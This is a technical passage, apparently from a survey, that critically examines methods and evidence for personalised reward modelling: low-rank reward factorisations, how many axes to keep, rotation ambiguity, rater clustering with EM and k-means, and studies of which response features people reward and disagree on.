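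*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also proves a limit on how far a model's error on new people can exceed its error in training. This limit shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a given total number of comparisons, the guarantee is strongest when every comparison comes from a different person. The result concerns generalisation to the population and does not mean that a single comparison is enough to learn a person's weights.

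**Variational reward factorisation**, from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, is designed to reflect that three comparisons reveal less about a person than thirty. It represents each rater as a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre is the estimated taste and whose width is the uncertainty. Each comparison yields a separate estimate, and more precise estimates count for more in the average. The model then converts the distances between the rater's distribution and K reference distributions into weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. Apart from running the language model, computing a new rater's weights takes under a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that fit the weights step by step.

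The model's predictions also move closer to 50% when the functions disagree. Suppose a rater has half their weight on a function that scores response A 3 units higher than B, and half on a function that scores B 1 unit higher than A. The average advantage of A is 1 unit, which normally means a 73% chance of choosing A. The variational model lowers this to 65%. That is sensible if the weights are even because little is known about the rater, but the formula makes the same reduction for someone who is known to value both functions equally.

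### How many axes to keep

Researchers have to choose the number of axes, because SVD returns as many as the table allows and a low-rank reward model can be fit with any K. They commonly use one of three rules, each of which can give the wrong number.

A scree plot shows how much variation each axis accounts for, from largest to smallest. The researcher looks for an elbow, where the steep part of the curve flattens into a tail, and keeps the axes before it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that prediction improved little beyond six functions for the simulated PRISM participants, which roughly matched the elbow. But the curve often bends gradually, and two researchers will see different elbows. One very strong axis, such as how generously people score, can also make real but weaker tastes look like part of the tail. PReF's procedure doesn't subtract item averages, so what its raters have in common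 can also take up an axis.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the visual judgment with a comparison to random data. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the axes that account for more variation than the corresponding axes in those tables. This is useful because chance correlations make some axes larger than others even in pure noise. With 100 raters and 50 unrelated items, each item supplies 2% of the variation, but the first axis typically accounts for nearly 6%. With 1,000 raters, it accounts for about 3%.

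An axis that passes this test is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still have nothing to do with taste. Some raters score more generously than others, and some answer "about the same" more often, and both differences can pass the test. With a very large sample, the test will also pass axes that are too weak to matter in practice. With few or unreliable judgments, it can miss real differences in taste.

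Developers of low-rank reward models mostly choose K by held-out accuracy. They hide some choices, fit the model with several values of K, and keep the value that best predicts the hidden choices. The developers of variational reward factorisation tried 4 to 20 functions. Accuracy peaked at 8 or 12, depending on the dataset, and then declined slightly. Such small differences are weak evidence that people have eight dimensions of taste rather than twelve.

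The best K also depends on how many comparisons each rater has made. More functions can describe a person in finer detail, but they take more comparisons to fit, so a low K may only mean that each rater made few. Extra functions can also raise accuracy by improving the model of what everybody likes. To check for this, a researcher can give all raters the same weights and see how much accuracy falls. Held-out accuracy also doesn't protect against flaws in the data. For example, a formatting error in LoRe's released code marked the rejected responses, which Eldagla and colleagues corrected.

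In experiments on synthetic raters, where researchers know the true number of tastes, the K that predicts best can be far from that number. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 raters from ten named concepts, and accuracy stopped improving by K = 4. This may be partly because the concepts overlapped. They had picked the ten from a set of twelve that amounted to only about five independent directions in the embedding. The reward-feature model, by contrast, did best with 32 or more functions (K ≥ 32) for raters built from 13 features. This is probably because the network could only approximate a quantity such as the share of adverbs, and several imperfect functions did so better than one.

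### Why the axes have no names of their own

Suppose a model has two axes, length and formality. A rater has a weight of 3 on length and 1 on formality, and response A is 2 units longer and 1 unit less formal than response B. The advantage of A for this rater is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

We can replace the two axes with their sum and their difference. A's lead over B is then 2 + (−1) = 1 on the sum and 2 − (−1) = 3 on the difference. If the rater's new weights are 2 and 1, A's advantage is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, as before. The same conversion works for every rater and every pair of responses, so both versions of the model predict the same choices, and no further comparisons could show which axes are right.

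The general rule takes one line. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$r_u = w_u^\top \phi = (w_u^\top R^{-1})(R\phi)$$

The functions become $R\phi$, the weights change to compensate, and the reward stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the data can determine each rater's reward function and the space the axes span, but not the individual axes. A similarity score between one axis and a concept such as "helpfulness" can take almost any value, depending on which $R$ the researcher uses.

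Researchers call the choice of $R$ a rotation, although $R$ may also stretch the axes or tilt them towards each other. Whether two latent axes are correlated depends on this choice. For example, if raters vary more in their taste for length than for formality, and the two tastes are unrelated, the weights on the sum and on the difference will still be correlated. A correlation between tastes for two features that the researcher measured directly, such as word count and number of headings, does not depend on the rotation.

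Researchers adopt a convention to get axes they can name. SVD makes the axes perpendicular and sorts them by how much variation they account for. Eldagla and colleagues suggest applying SVD to the personal deviations and then using varimax, which rotates the axes until each has a few large coefficients and many close to zero. These axes are easier to describe, but another convention would produce different names from the same raters' choices.

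LoRe's rule that weights must be non-negative and sum to one reduces the sets of reward functions that fit equally well, but still leaves more than one. If K is 2 and every rater lies between 30% and 70% of the way along the line from one function to the other, the researcher could move the functions further apart along that line and recalculate the percentages without changing any rater's reward. The ends of the line are fixed only if some raters sit exactly on them, and even then the researcher has to assume that nobody could be more extreme.

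It is therefore safer to compare two fitted models by their predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into halves and estimated a population direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, from each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 would mean they were identical, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92.

### When a middling length is best

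All four of these models are linear in the personal weights. An ideal-point model instead gives each rater a best length $c_u$ and subtracts reward for any distance from it:

$$r_u(y) = -(\text{length}(y) - c_u)^2$$

If three responses have one, three and five paragraphs, their rewards are −4, 0 and −4 for a rater whose ideal is three paragraphs. A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so a linear model with length as its only feature would wrongly imply that this rater doesn't care about length. For a rater whose ideal is five paragraphs, the rewards are −16, −4 and 0. A linear model would correctly predict that this rater prefers longer responses within this range, but it would also predict that fifty paragraphs are better still.

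The two kinds of model are closer than they look. Multiplying out the square gives

$$r_u(y) = -\text{length}(y)^2 + 2c_u\,\text{length}(y) - c_u^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on choices. The first term is the same for every rater. The only difference between raters that affects their choices is therefore the middle term, which is a weight on length. The example shows this, since subtracting the first rater's rewards from the second's leaves −12, −4 and 4, which rise in equal steps. A linear model can therefore represent any number of ideal lengths with one axis of difference, as long as its shared functions include squared length.

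Whether a low-rank reward model has such a function depends on how it computes its functions. In its tests, LoRe used weighted sums of the numbers in a frozen embedding, so squared length would be available only if the embedding already contained something like it. The reward-feature model retrains the whole language model and could in principle learn squared length. Other models build in the ideal point. PAL, for example, scores a response by its distance from each rater's own point in a learned space.

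People may also differ in how much they mind a response that misses their ideal length. Of two raters whose ideal is three paragraphs, one may hardly mind five while the other finds five intolerable. The squared term then needs a personal weight too, so a linear model will produce two axes of difference even though both concern only length.

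## Do raters fall into a few distinct groups?

A factor model can place raters anywhere along its axes. If raters instead fall into a few types, most are close to one of a few points, with hardly anyone in between. A company could then offer users three or four versions of a model rather than a set of sliders. Researchers have several ways to sort raters into groups, but these methods produce groups from almost any data, even when there are no real types.

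### Sorting raters and refitting rewards

The simplest method, k-means clustering, starts from a few numbers for each rater, such as estimated weights on length and hedging. The researcher chooses the number of groups, K, and K starting points. A computer assigns each rater to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its raters, and repeats both steps until no rater changes group. K-means is a form of hard clustering, which means that each rater belongs to only one group.

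A mixture model works directly from choices. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of K groups and that each group has its own reward function. If $\pi_k$ is the share of raters in group $k$, the probability of everything rater $u$ chose is

$$P(\text{choices of } u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j} P(\text{choice}_{u,j} \mid \text{reward of group } k)$$

Expectation–maximisation (EM) sorts raters into groups and fits the rewards for each group when the researcher knows neither in advance. Because each task is easy given the result of the other, EM starts with a guess at the rewards and then alternates between sorting the raters and refitting the rewards.

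Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each judge ten pairs of responses, and in each pair one response is one unit longer than the other. They pick the longer response 7, 3, 9 and 1 times. A researcher decides to sort them into two groups and guesses that Group 1 has a weight of +2 on length and Group 2 a weight of 0. Members of Group 1 would pick the longer response with probability 0.88, and those of Group 2 with probability 0.5.

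In the expectation step, the computer calculates how probable each rater's ten choices are under each group's reward. Carla's choices have a probability of 0.038 under Group 1's reward and 0.001 under Group 2's, so she joins Group 1. Ana's have probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.0010, so she joins Group 2, and so do Ben and Dev. In the maximisation step, the computer refits each group's weight to its members' choices. Carla picked the longer response 9 times out of 10, which gives Group 1 a weight of ln(9/1) = 2.20. The members of Group 2 picked it 11 times out of 30, which gives Group 2 a weight of ln(11/19) = −0.55.

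| Round | Group 1 | Refitted weight | Group 2 | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | | +2.00 | | 0.00 |
| 1 | Carla | +2.20 | Ana, Ben, Dev | −0.55 |
| 2 | Ana, Carla | +1.39 | Ben, Dev | −1.39 |
| 3 | Ana, Carla | +1.39 | Ben, Dev | −1.39 |

In the second round, Ana's choices are about twice as probable under Group 1's new reward as under Group 2's, so she moves to Group 1. The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

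The standard version of EM gives Ana a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning her to one. If the groups are equally large, her probability of belonging to Group 1 would be 68% at the start of the second round, and her choices would count with that weight when EM refits Group 1. The 68% describes the researcher's uncertainty about which group Ana belongs to, and more choices from her would reduce it. It doesn't mean that her taste is a blend of the two groups' tastes.

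The computer found two groups here because the researcher asked for two. Estimated separately, Ana's weight would be 0.85 and Carla's 2.20, but the fitted model gives both 1.39. A poor starting guess can also lead to a poor grouping, so researchers usually repeat the procedure from many starting points and keep the best fit.

### Blends of prototypes in PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) lets raters fall between the groups. It is an ideal-point model in which each rater's best point is a weighted blend of K shared prototypes. If the ideal length is one paragraph for one prototype and five for another, a rater with half their weight on each prefers three. The model learns the prototypes from everyone's choices, along with a map that turns text embeddings into positions. In a second version, the prototypes change with the prompt. The researchers describe their approach as mixture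 modelling, but because raters can be blends, it is closer to the low-rank reward models. As in LoRe, the weights sum to one, so K prototypes let raters differ in at most K − 1 dimensions.

PAL was first tested on simulated raters, each with one interest, such as art, mathematics or sports. A rater interested in art agreed with statements an art lover would make and rejected the rest. The number of interests ranged from two to six. As the number of prototypes approached the number of interests, accuracy on new questions rose towards 100%. This took a lot of data, with 10,000 raters per interest and 1,000 answers per rater.

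The revised *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller simulation, with 100 raters in three groups and 100 comparisons from each. Accuracy was 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. Results were similar when the simulated raters were blends, spread out between three prototypes. In both cases, a model with three prototypes placed them close to the true ones. PAL can therefore find the right number of prototypes in a population that has no separate groups.

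The 2024 paper also used real ratings of summaries of Reddit posts, from the ten workers who had made the most comparisons. Accuracy was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. In another test, with more workers from the same dataset, overall accuracy stayed between 61.25% and 61.45% with any number of prototypes from one to ten. Extra prototypes made almost no difference on these real ratings, although they had clearly helped with the simulated groups.

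Chen, Rege and colleagues blame the way the ratings were collected. The workers followed written rules for judging a summary, and the organisers kept only workers who agreed with them often enough. A small number of workers supplied most of the comparisons. The ratings may therefore reflect the rules more than the workers' own tastes. The researchers see the same problem in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of judgments on generated images, where people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs judged by more than one person.

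This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require comparing these workers with others who judged similar summaries without the rules. PAL may also have missed real differences. It used a small network on top of a frozen embedding, and a standard reward model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted the same kind of choices more accurately, at 65.8%.

A test in the revised paper gives another reason for doubt. It uses a version of the summary data in which other researchers had replaced the workers' choices with rule-based ones, so that a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. A version of PAL that also retrained the underlying language model predicted 92.8% of these choices, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained on everyone. But the version most like the one in the 2024 test, with fixed ideal points and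 a small network on a frozen embedding, reached only 52.9%, little better than guessing, even though it had two prototypes and the data contained two groups with opposite tastes. The embedding was different from the one in the 2024 test, so the comparison is imperfect, but the flat results on real summaries could easily mean either that the workers had no groups or that the model could not detect them.

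### Groups that experimenters built in

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that raters fall into groups, because they want to be fair to minorities. They prove that a single reward function must fit a group badly if the group's tastes are distinctive, and that the unavoidable error grows as the group's share of the raters shrinks. They learn one reward function per group using EM with hard assignment, as in the example above, then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

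To test the sorting, the researchers had GPT-4 play raters with two sets of instructions about what to prefer, using 30 training raters for each set. They told EM to look for two groups, and after four rounds it had put every rater in the right one. This is good evidence that EM can recover groups when they exist and the researcher knows how many there are. The experiment also shows that a single reward model can predict a minority group's choices poorly. When the two groups were the same size, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

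In *SharedRep-RLHF*, a successor to MaxMin-RLHF, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) also assume from the start that raters fall into groups, and they assume that the researcher already knows who belongs to which. They repeated an experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper in which most raters like positive film reviews and a minority likes short ones. MaxMin-RLHF came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority made up about 20% of the raters, because a smaller group supplies too little data to learn a separate reward function. Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from all raters and gives each group its own weights on those traits. It is essentially a low-rank reward model with groups in place of individual raters.

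The sixty simulated raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* were also built to form groups, three in this case, but clustering only partly recovered them. The researchers described each rater by the average embedding and the length of the responses that rater preferred, then ran k-means from 20 starting points. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for random sorting, was 0.443. The silhouette score, which compares how close raters are to their own group and to the next nearest, was only 0.199 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since these raters did belong to distinct groups, a low silhouette score can't rule out real groups.

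This procedure also could not have found that there were no groups, because the researchers tried two to six groups and kept the number with the best silhouette score, which cannot be calculated for a single group. Separate reward models for the three clusters raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, but the single model they were compared with did worse than guessing, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

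### Groups sought among people

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) looked for groups among the real workers who rated the Reddit summaries. They trained a model to represent each of 21 workers as a list of sixteen numbers, split the workers into two groups by these lists, and trained a reward model for each group. The two reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody.

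All three figures are close to what guessing would give, so the models had learned little about what any of the workers liked. The lists also show little sign of groups. The highest similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues report between two workers is 0.45, on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. If the lists were random, the most similar of the 210 pairs of workers would typically reach about 0.6. Both results make it hard to see the two groups as types of people.

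A much larger project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), invited 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that a company can train a model to follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

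Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then uses principal components analysis to find the two axes that account for the most variation. This method is closely related to taking the SVD of the table after subtracting each column's average. The two axes give each participant a position on a flat map, and k-means then sorts the positions into groups, in this case two.

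K-means with K = 2 would produce two groups even if the map showed a single cloud of people with no gap in it. Suppose opinion on the main axis follows a bell curve. K-means would cut the curve in half at the middle, where people are most concentrated. The averages of the two halves would be 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split would account for 64% of the variation on that axis, even though no gap separates the halves. Polis also lists the statements on which the groups differ most, and that list would look convincing here too, because people at opposite ends of an axis do vote differently.

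Huang and colleagues used the groups to decide which statements to include. For each statement $s$ they calculated a group-aware consensus score, by multiplying the shares of the groups that would agree:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the final constitution's cut-off of 0.723. If nobody in one group agrees, it scores 0, regardless of how many people in the other group do. The average score was 0.64, equivalent to 80% agreement in each group. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) likewise describes high consensus on most statements.

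The score is useful even if the groups are arbitrary, since it is higher for statements that people on both sides of the main axis accept. But the participants voted on principles and never compared responses. Two people may agree that a chatbot should be respectful and still choose different responses to a question about religion. The two opinion groups would therefore be weak evidence about types of rater even if there were a wide gap between them.

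### Why correlations cannot separate types from axes

Sorting raters into K types can produce exactly the same correlations as placing them along K − 1 axes. Suppose each rater has three scores, for how much they like length, headings and bold type. Each score is the rater's hidden position $z$ times a fixed number, called a loading, plus unrelated error that brings the score's variance to 1. The loadings are 0.8 for length, 0.7 for headings and 0.6 for bold type.

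One population has two types of rater, with half at $z = +1$, who like elaborate responses, and half at $z = -1$, who like plain ones. In another population, $z$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so raters don't fall into types. The correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings times the variance of $z$. Since the variance is 1 in both populations, both have a correlation of 0.56 between length and headings, 0.48 between length and bold type, and 0.42 between headings and bold type.

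The general case works the same way. If raters come in K groups and the scores are unrelated within each group, the covariances between the scores are

$$\text{Cov} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^\top + \Psi$$

where $\mu_k$ lists the average scores in group $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ lists the averages over everyone, and $\Psi$ holds the variation within groups. The differences $\mu_k - \bar{\mu}$ add up to zero when weighted by group size, so once we know K − 1 of them we can work out the last. They therefore span at most K − 1 dimensions, and a factor model with K − 1 axes reproduces every covariance.

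Conversely, any correlations that fit a factor model with K − 1 axes also fit a model with K types. With one axis, a researcher can replace the bell curve with two equal groups, one on each side of the middle. With two axes, three equal groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle can replace a round cloud, because both have the same variance in every direction. With three axes, four equal groups at the corners of a regular tetrahedron work the same way.

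Scree plots and parallel analysis use only correlations, so they can't show whether raters fall into distinct groups or vary continuously. The axes that Polis finds before it sorts people into groups can't show this either. To find out, a researcher has to look at how raters are distributed along the axes.

### Gaps, and groups that come back

If raters fall into distinct types, few should lie between them. This gap is easy to miss when each person has made few choices. Suppose each person judges six pairs. Half are Anas, who pick the longer response with probability 0.73, and half are Bens, who pick it with probability 0.27, so nobody lies between the two types.

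| Times the rater picks the longer response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 8% | 17% | 18% | 15% | 18% | 17% | 8% |

The shares are nearly flat from one to five, and the slight dip at three would be noticeable only in a large sample. When each rater judges forty pairs, the counts cluster around 11 and 29, and only about 1% of raters land between 18 and 22. PRISM has about six conversations per person, so even types this distinct might not show up in its data. Gaps are even harder to see when groups overlap. Two equally large bell-shaped groups of the same width form two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and measurement error widens both groups.

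A second sign of real types is that the same groups reappear in new samples. To test this, a researcher can randomly split the raters in half, cluster each half separately, and then assign every rater to a group twice, once using each half's clusters. The two sets of assignments should mostly agree if the types are real and the data are good enough to show them. If the raters instead form a round cloud, k-means can divide it in almost any direction, so the two halves will often give different groups.

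A convincing case for distinct types of rater needs both a gap between the groups and groups that recur when the clustering is repeated. Recurrence alone isn't enough because k-means can find the same two groups every time without a gap. When raters vary much more along one axis than the others, it will split them near the middle of that axis, even though most raters are close to the border.

None of the evidence above meets this standard. The simulations can't, because the experimenters decided in advance that there would be groups. In PAL's test on real summaries, extra prototypes did not help, and even if they had, that would not have shown a gap. Shashidhar and colleagues clustered their 21 workers once and did not check for the same groups in a second sample. Huang and colleagues report two groups from one set of votes without testing for a gap, but they have released the votes, so others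 could run both tests. In Community Alignment, which has far more raters, the distribution of value preferences has a single peak, which counts against widely separated types there.

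## What do people reward in responses, and are those the things they differ on?

Several studies report that a few categories, features or factors account for most human preferences. Most of these studies don't separate choices by who made them, so they don't show that people differ in only a few dimensions. Such a study would find plenty of structure even if one person had made every choice, since that person might want accuracy in one answer and a joke in another.

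### Twenty-one reasons for 18,319 choices

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", and compares this result to the Big Five personality traits.

The researchers began with 33,000 conversations from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and kept 18,319 that were in English and had a single user message and a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o each prompt, both responses and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons behind the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which GPT-4o merged into 230 categories. The researchers dropped every category that appeared in fewer than 1% of the comparisons, which left 21. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, conciseness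 in 15% and humour in 1.4%.

In this analysis, the rows are comparisons and the columns are reasons that GPT-4o inferred. The analysis doesn't link choices made by the same person, so the 89% cannot be a share of the variation between individuals. It describes how much of GPT-4o's output remains after the 1% cut-off. How that output was counted is unclear, because the paper also describes the figure as a share of the dataset and as a share of the 4,469 distinct reasons. The published counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752 distinct reasons, or 62% of the 4,469, so the 89% probably reflects how often the reasons occurred.

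Coverage of this kind favours common reasons, whether or not people disagree about them. If 0.5% of users chose every response for its political slant, that category would fall below the cut-off, even though it would set those users apart from everyone else. Clarity covers nearly half of the comparisons, but few people want less of it. The researchers also told GPT-4o to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness count as two categories, though a factor model might need only one axis for both. The figure of 21 could therefore easily be too high or too low as a count of the dimensions on which people differ.

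The researchers checked GPT-4o's reasons with 50 people in the United States, who each looked at 20 comparisons. The researchers told participants which response most people preferred, and participants ticked the reasons they thought explained it. The options were GPT-4o's reason for that choice, four reasons taken from elsewhere in the dataset, and "other reason(s)". Participants ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, much more often than a reason from elsewhere, and ticked "other" 8% of the time. This is good evidence that the reasons make sense to people. But participants were guessing why the majority chose a response, so their answers don't show what they themselves preferred or whether they would have disagreed with one another.

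A plausible reason for people's choices can also fail to predict them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports on a project in which people talk to two anonymous models at once and compare them. The researchers had a language model explain choices it had seen, and turned these explanations into features, such as whether a response cites named sources. They then had the features scored again without revealing which response had won. Adding these blind scores made predictions of people's choices 1.4 percentage points worse.

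### Principal components of chosen and rejected responses

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use embeddings instead of inferred reasons. For each comparison, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then use principal components analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a reward function. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models and give helpfulness, safety and humour as examples of the dimensions they extract. According to a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first function follows the majority preference and the others specialise in different attributes.

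The choices have surprisingly little influence on these directions. If $\Delta$ is one row of the table and $m$ is the average row, the analysis works from the covariances

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \Delta\Delta^\top - mm^\top$$

If a rater had picked the other response, $\Delta$ would have become $-\Delta$, and $\Delta\Delta^\top$ would have stayed the same. Choices therefore affect the result only through $m$, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. The rest depends on which pairs people saw. If the researcher doesn't subtract $m$, the choices have no effect on the directions.

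Suppose the two responses in a pair typically differ more in length (a standard deviation of 3) than in accuracy (a standard deviation of 1), and every rater always picks the more accurate one. The first principal component would be length, and it would account for 96% of the variation, even though no rater cares about length and they all agree on every pair.

The components can still be useful for personalisation. Luo and colleagues adapt to a user by estimating weights on the reward functions from a small set of that user's choices. A researcher could study whether and how those weights vary between people. But the number of components isn't evidence of whether individual differences reduce to a few dimensions, since the method produces as many components as the embedding has numbers.

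### Features that divide annotators

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring individual differences. It trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets, using the difference between the two responses' embeddings as input. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that here describes each pair of responses with a fixed set of features. The main table has a row for each pair and a column for each of 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and then names the feature.

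On average, these features achieve about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. That is impressive for so few features, but the researchers chose the number 32. A larger set predicted choices no better. It had more near-duplicates, but also more distinct features. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. All of these features are ways in which responses differ.

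People prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting in nearly every dataset, but other preferences vary by dataset. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. On Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, whereas HH-RLHF annotators tend to reject responses that comply with violent or illegal requests.

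These conflicts show that a preference measured in one dataset may not hold in another, but they aren't necessarily due to differences between people, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. In Community Alignment, for example, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues attribute this to relevance. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response suggested renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly.

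Community Alignment also records who made each choice, which allowed the researchers to estimate a separate effect of each feature for each annotator. They assumed that the effects of feature $j$ follow a bell curve across annotators $a$:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the average effect of feature $j$ and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of that effect between annotators. The table shows six features. The last column is the share of annotators whose preference is opposite to the average, calculated from the other two columns by assuming a normal distribution.

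| Feature of the response | Average effect | Spread between annotators | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
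| Focus on emotions and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | about 40% |

The features people reward only partly overlap with the ones they differ on. Practical suggestions and lists have about the same average effect, but nearly everyone wants practical suggestions, while almost a fifth of annotators prefer prose to lists. The share of annotators with the opposite preference can be misleading on its own, because annotators split almost evenly on emotional focus (last row), yet it has little effect on anyone's choices.

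The ranking of features by how much they divide annotators is also fairly similar across different groups of people. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two halves and ranked the features separately for each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Formatting divides annotators the most, which fits with how strongly emoji divided Arena users in the study by Fradkin and colleagues.

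It is still unclear how many dimensions these differences have. The estimated effects form a table suited to factor analysis, with a row for each annotator and a column for each feature. But the researchers summarise each column separately, which doesn't show whether annotators who like prose also like cultural reflection. The two most divisive features both contrast prose with structure, so a single dimension might account for both.

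The researchers then personalised only the weight on prose and kept the population's values for everything else. A company might want to do the same, because matching a user's taste in formatting is less risky than matching their politics. Using up to 16 conversations from each annotator improved prediction of their other choices by as much as 1.1%, measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The gain is small but statistically significant, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain on the same dataset from fitting personal weights on learned reward functions.

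### Groups that reward the same traits

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) starts from a prepared list of traits instead of learning features. Each row is again a pair of responses. For each trait, a language model marks which response shows it more, and the researchers compare these marks with people's choices. The resulting "strength" runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the responses in many pairs differ on the trait and people usually choose the one that shows it more. On Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11, while conciseness scored −0.09.

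They also used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The pattern was the same for other traits. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo rewarded similar things, but experts did so less strongly.

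This looks like a difference in emphasis rather than direction, but each human set pools the choices of several annotators. If one response in every pair were clearly more verbose, a strength of 0.30 would mean that the more verbose response won 65% of the time. That could happen if all the experts slightly preferred verbose responses, or if most strongly preferred them and a minority strongly preferred concise ones.

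### Thirty ratings and four factors

HUMAINE's four dimensions come from a factor analysis of questionnaire ratings, so they look a lot like the broad traits of personality psychology. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 514 people in the United States each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or finding gift ideas, with a different model for each. They rated their experience on 30 metrics, including usefulness, tone, accuracy and transparency.

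The columns in this analysis are the 30 metrics. The paper doesn't specify the rows, but each is presumably one person's ratings of one conversation, which would make 3,084 rows. Ratings on two metrics can be correlated because some people rate more generously than others, but also because some conversations go better than others. A model that misunderstands a question, for example, will probably score badly on accuracy, usefulness and clarity. These differences between conversations would produce factors even if one person had rated all of them.

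The factors also leave out how much each person cares about a metric. Two people might agree on every rating, scoring one model higher on accuracy and the other higher on tone, yet prefer different models because one of them values accuracy more. They would look the same in a factor analysis of the metrics.

The data did not clearly point to four factors either. Four had eigenvalues above 1, meaning that each accounted for more variation than a single metric contributes. Models with three or five factors gave impossible results, with the factors explaining more than 100% of a metric's variation. When Petrova and colleagues tested five factors they had planned in advance, some correlations between them exceeded the maximum of 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. They concluded that participants barely distinguished these qualities. They settled on task performance,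 communication style, interaction fluidity and trust as a compromise between the data and conceptual detail. They kept adaptiveness with fluidity, although it too had largely merged with task performance.

Later HUMAINE data suggest even fewer factors. Participants now compare two models on the four dimensions and pick an overall winner, and Prolific reports that one factor explains 65% of the variation in these five answers. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which people's overall impression influences their separate ratings. Prolific also suggests that this 65% is a natural ceiling for prediction, since its models predict about 66% of choices correctly. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two percentages are on different scales. Random guessing explains 0% of the variation but still predicts 50% of the choices correctly.

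HUMAINE contains some evidence about individuals. Prolific classified 48,864 votes by whether the verdict on each dimension matched the overall choice, was a tie or went against it. In about 42% of votes, nearly every dimension matched. In 41%, some matched and the rest tied, and in 17% at least one went against the overall choice. Prolific also sorted votes into a finer set of patterns and found that people who had shown a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again.

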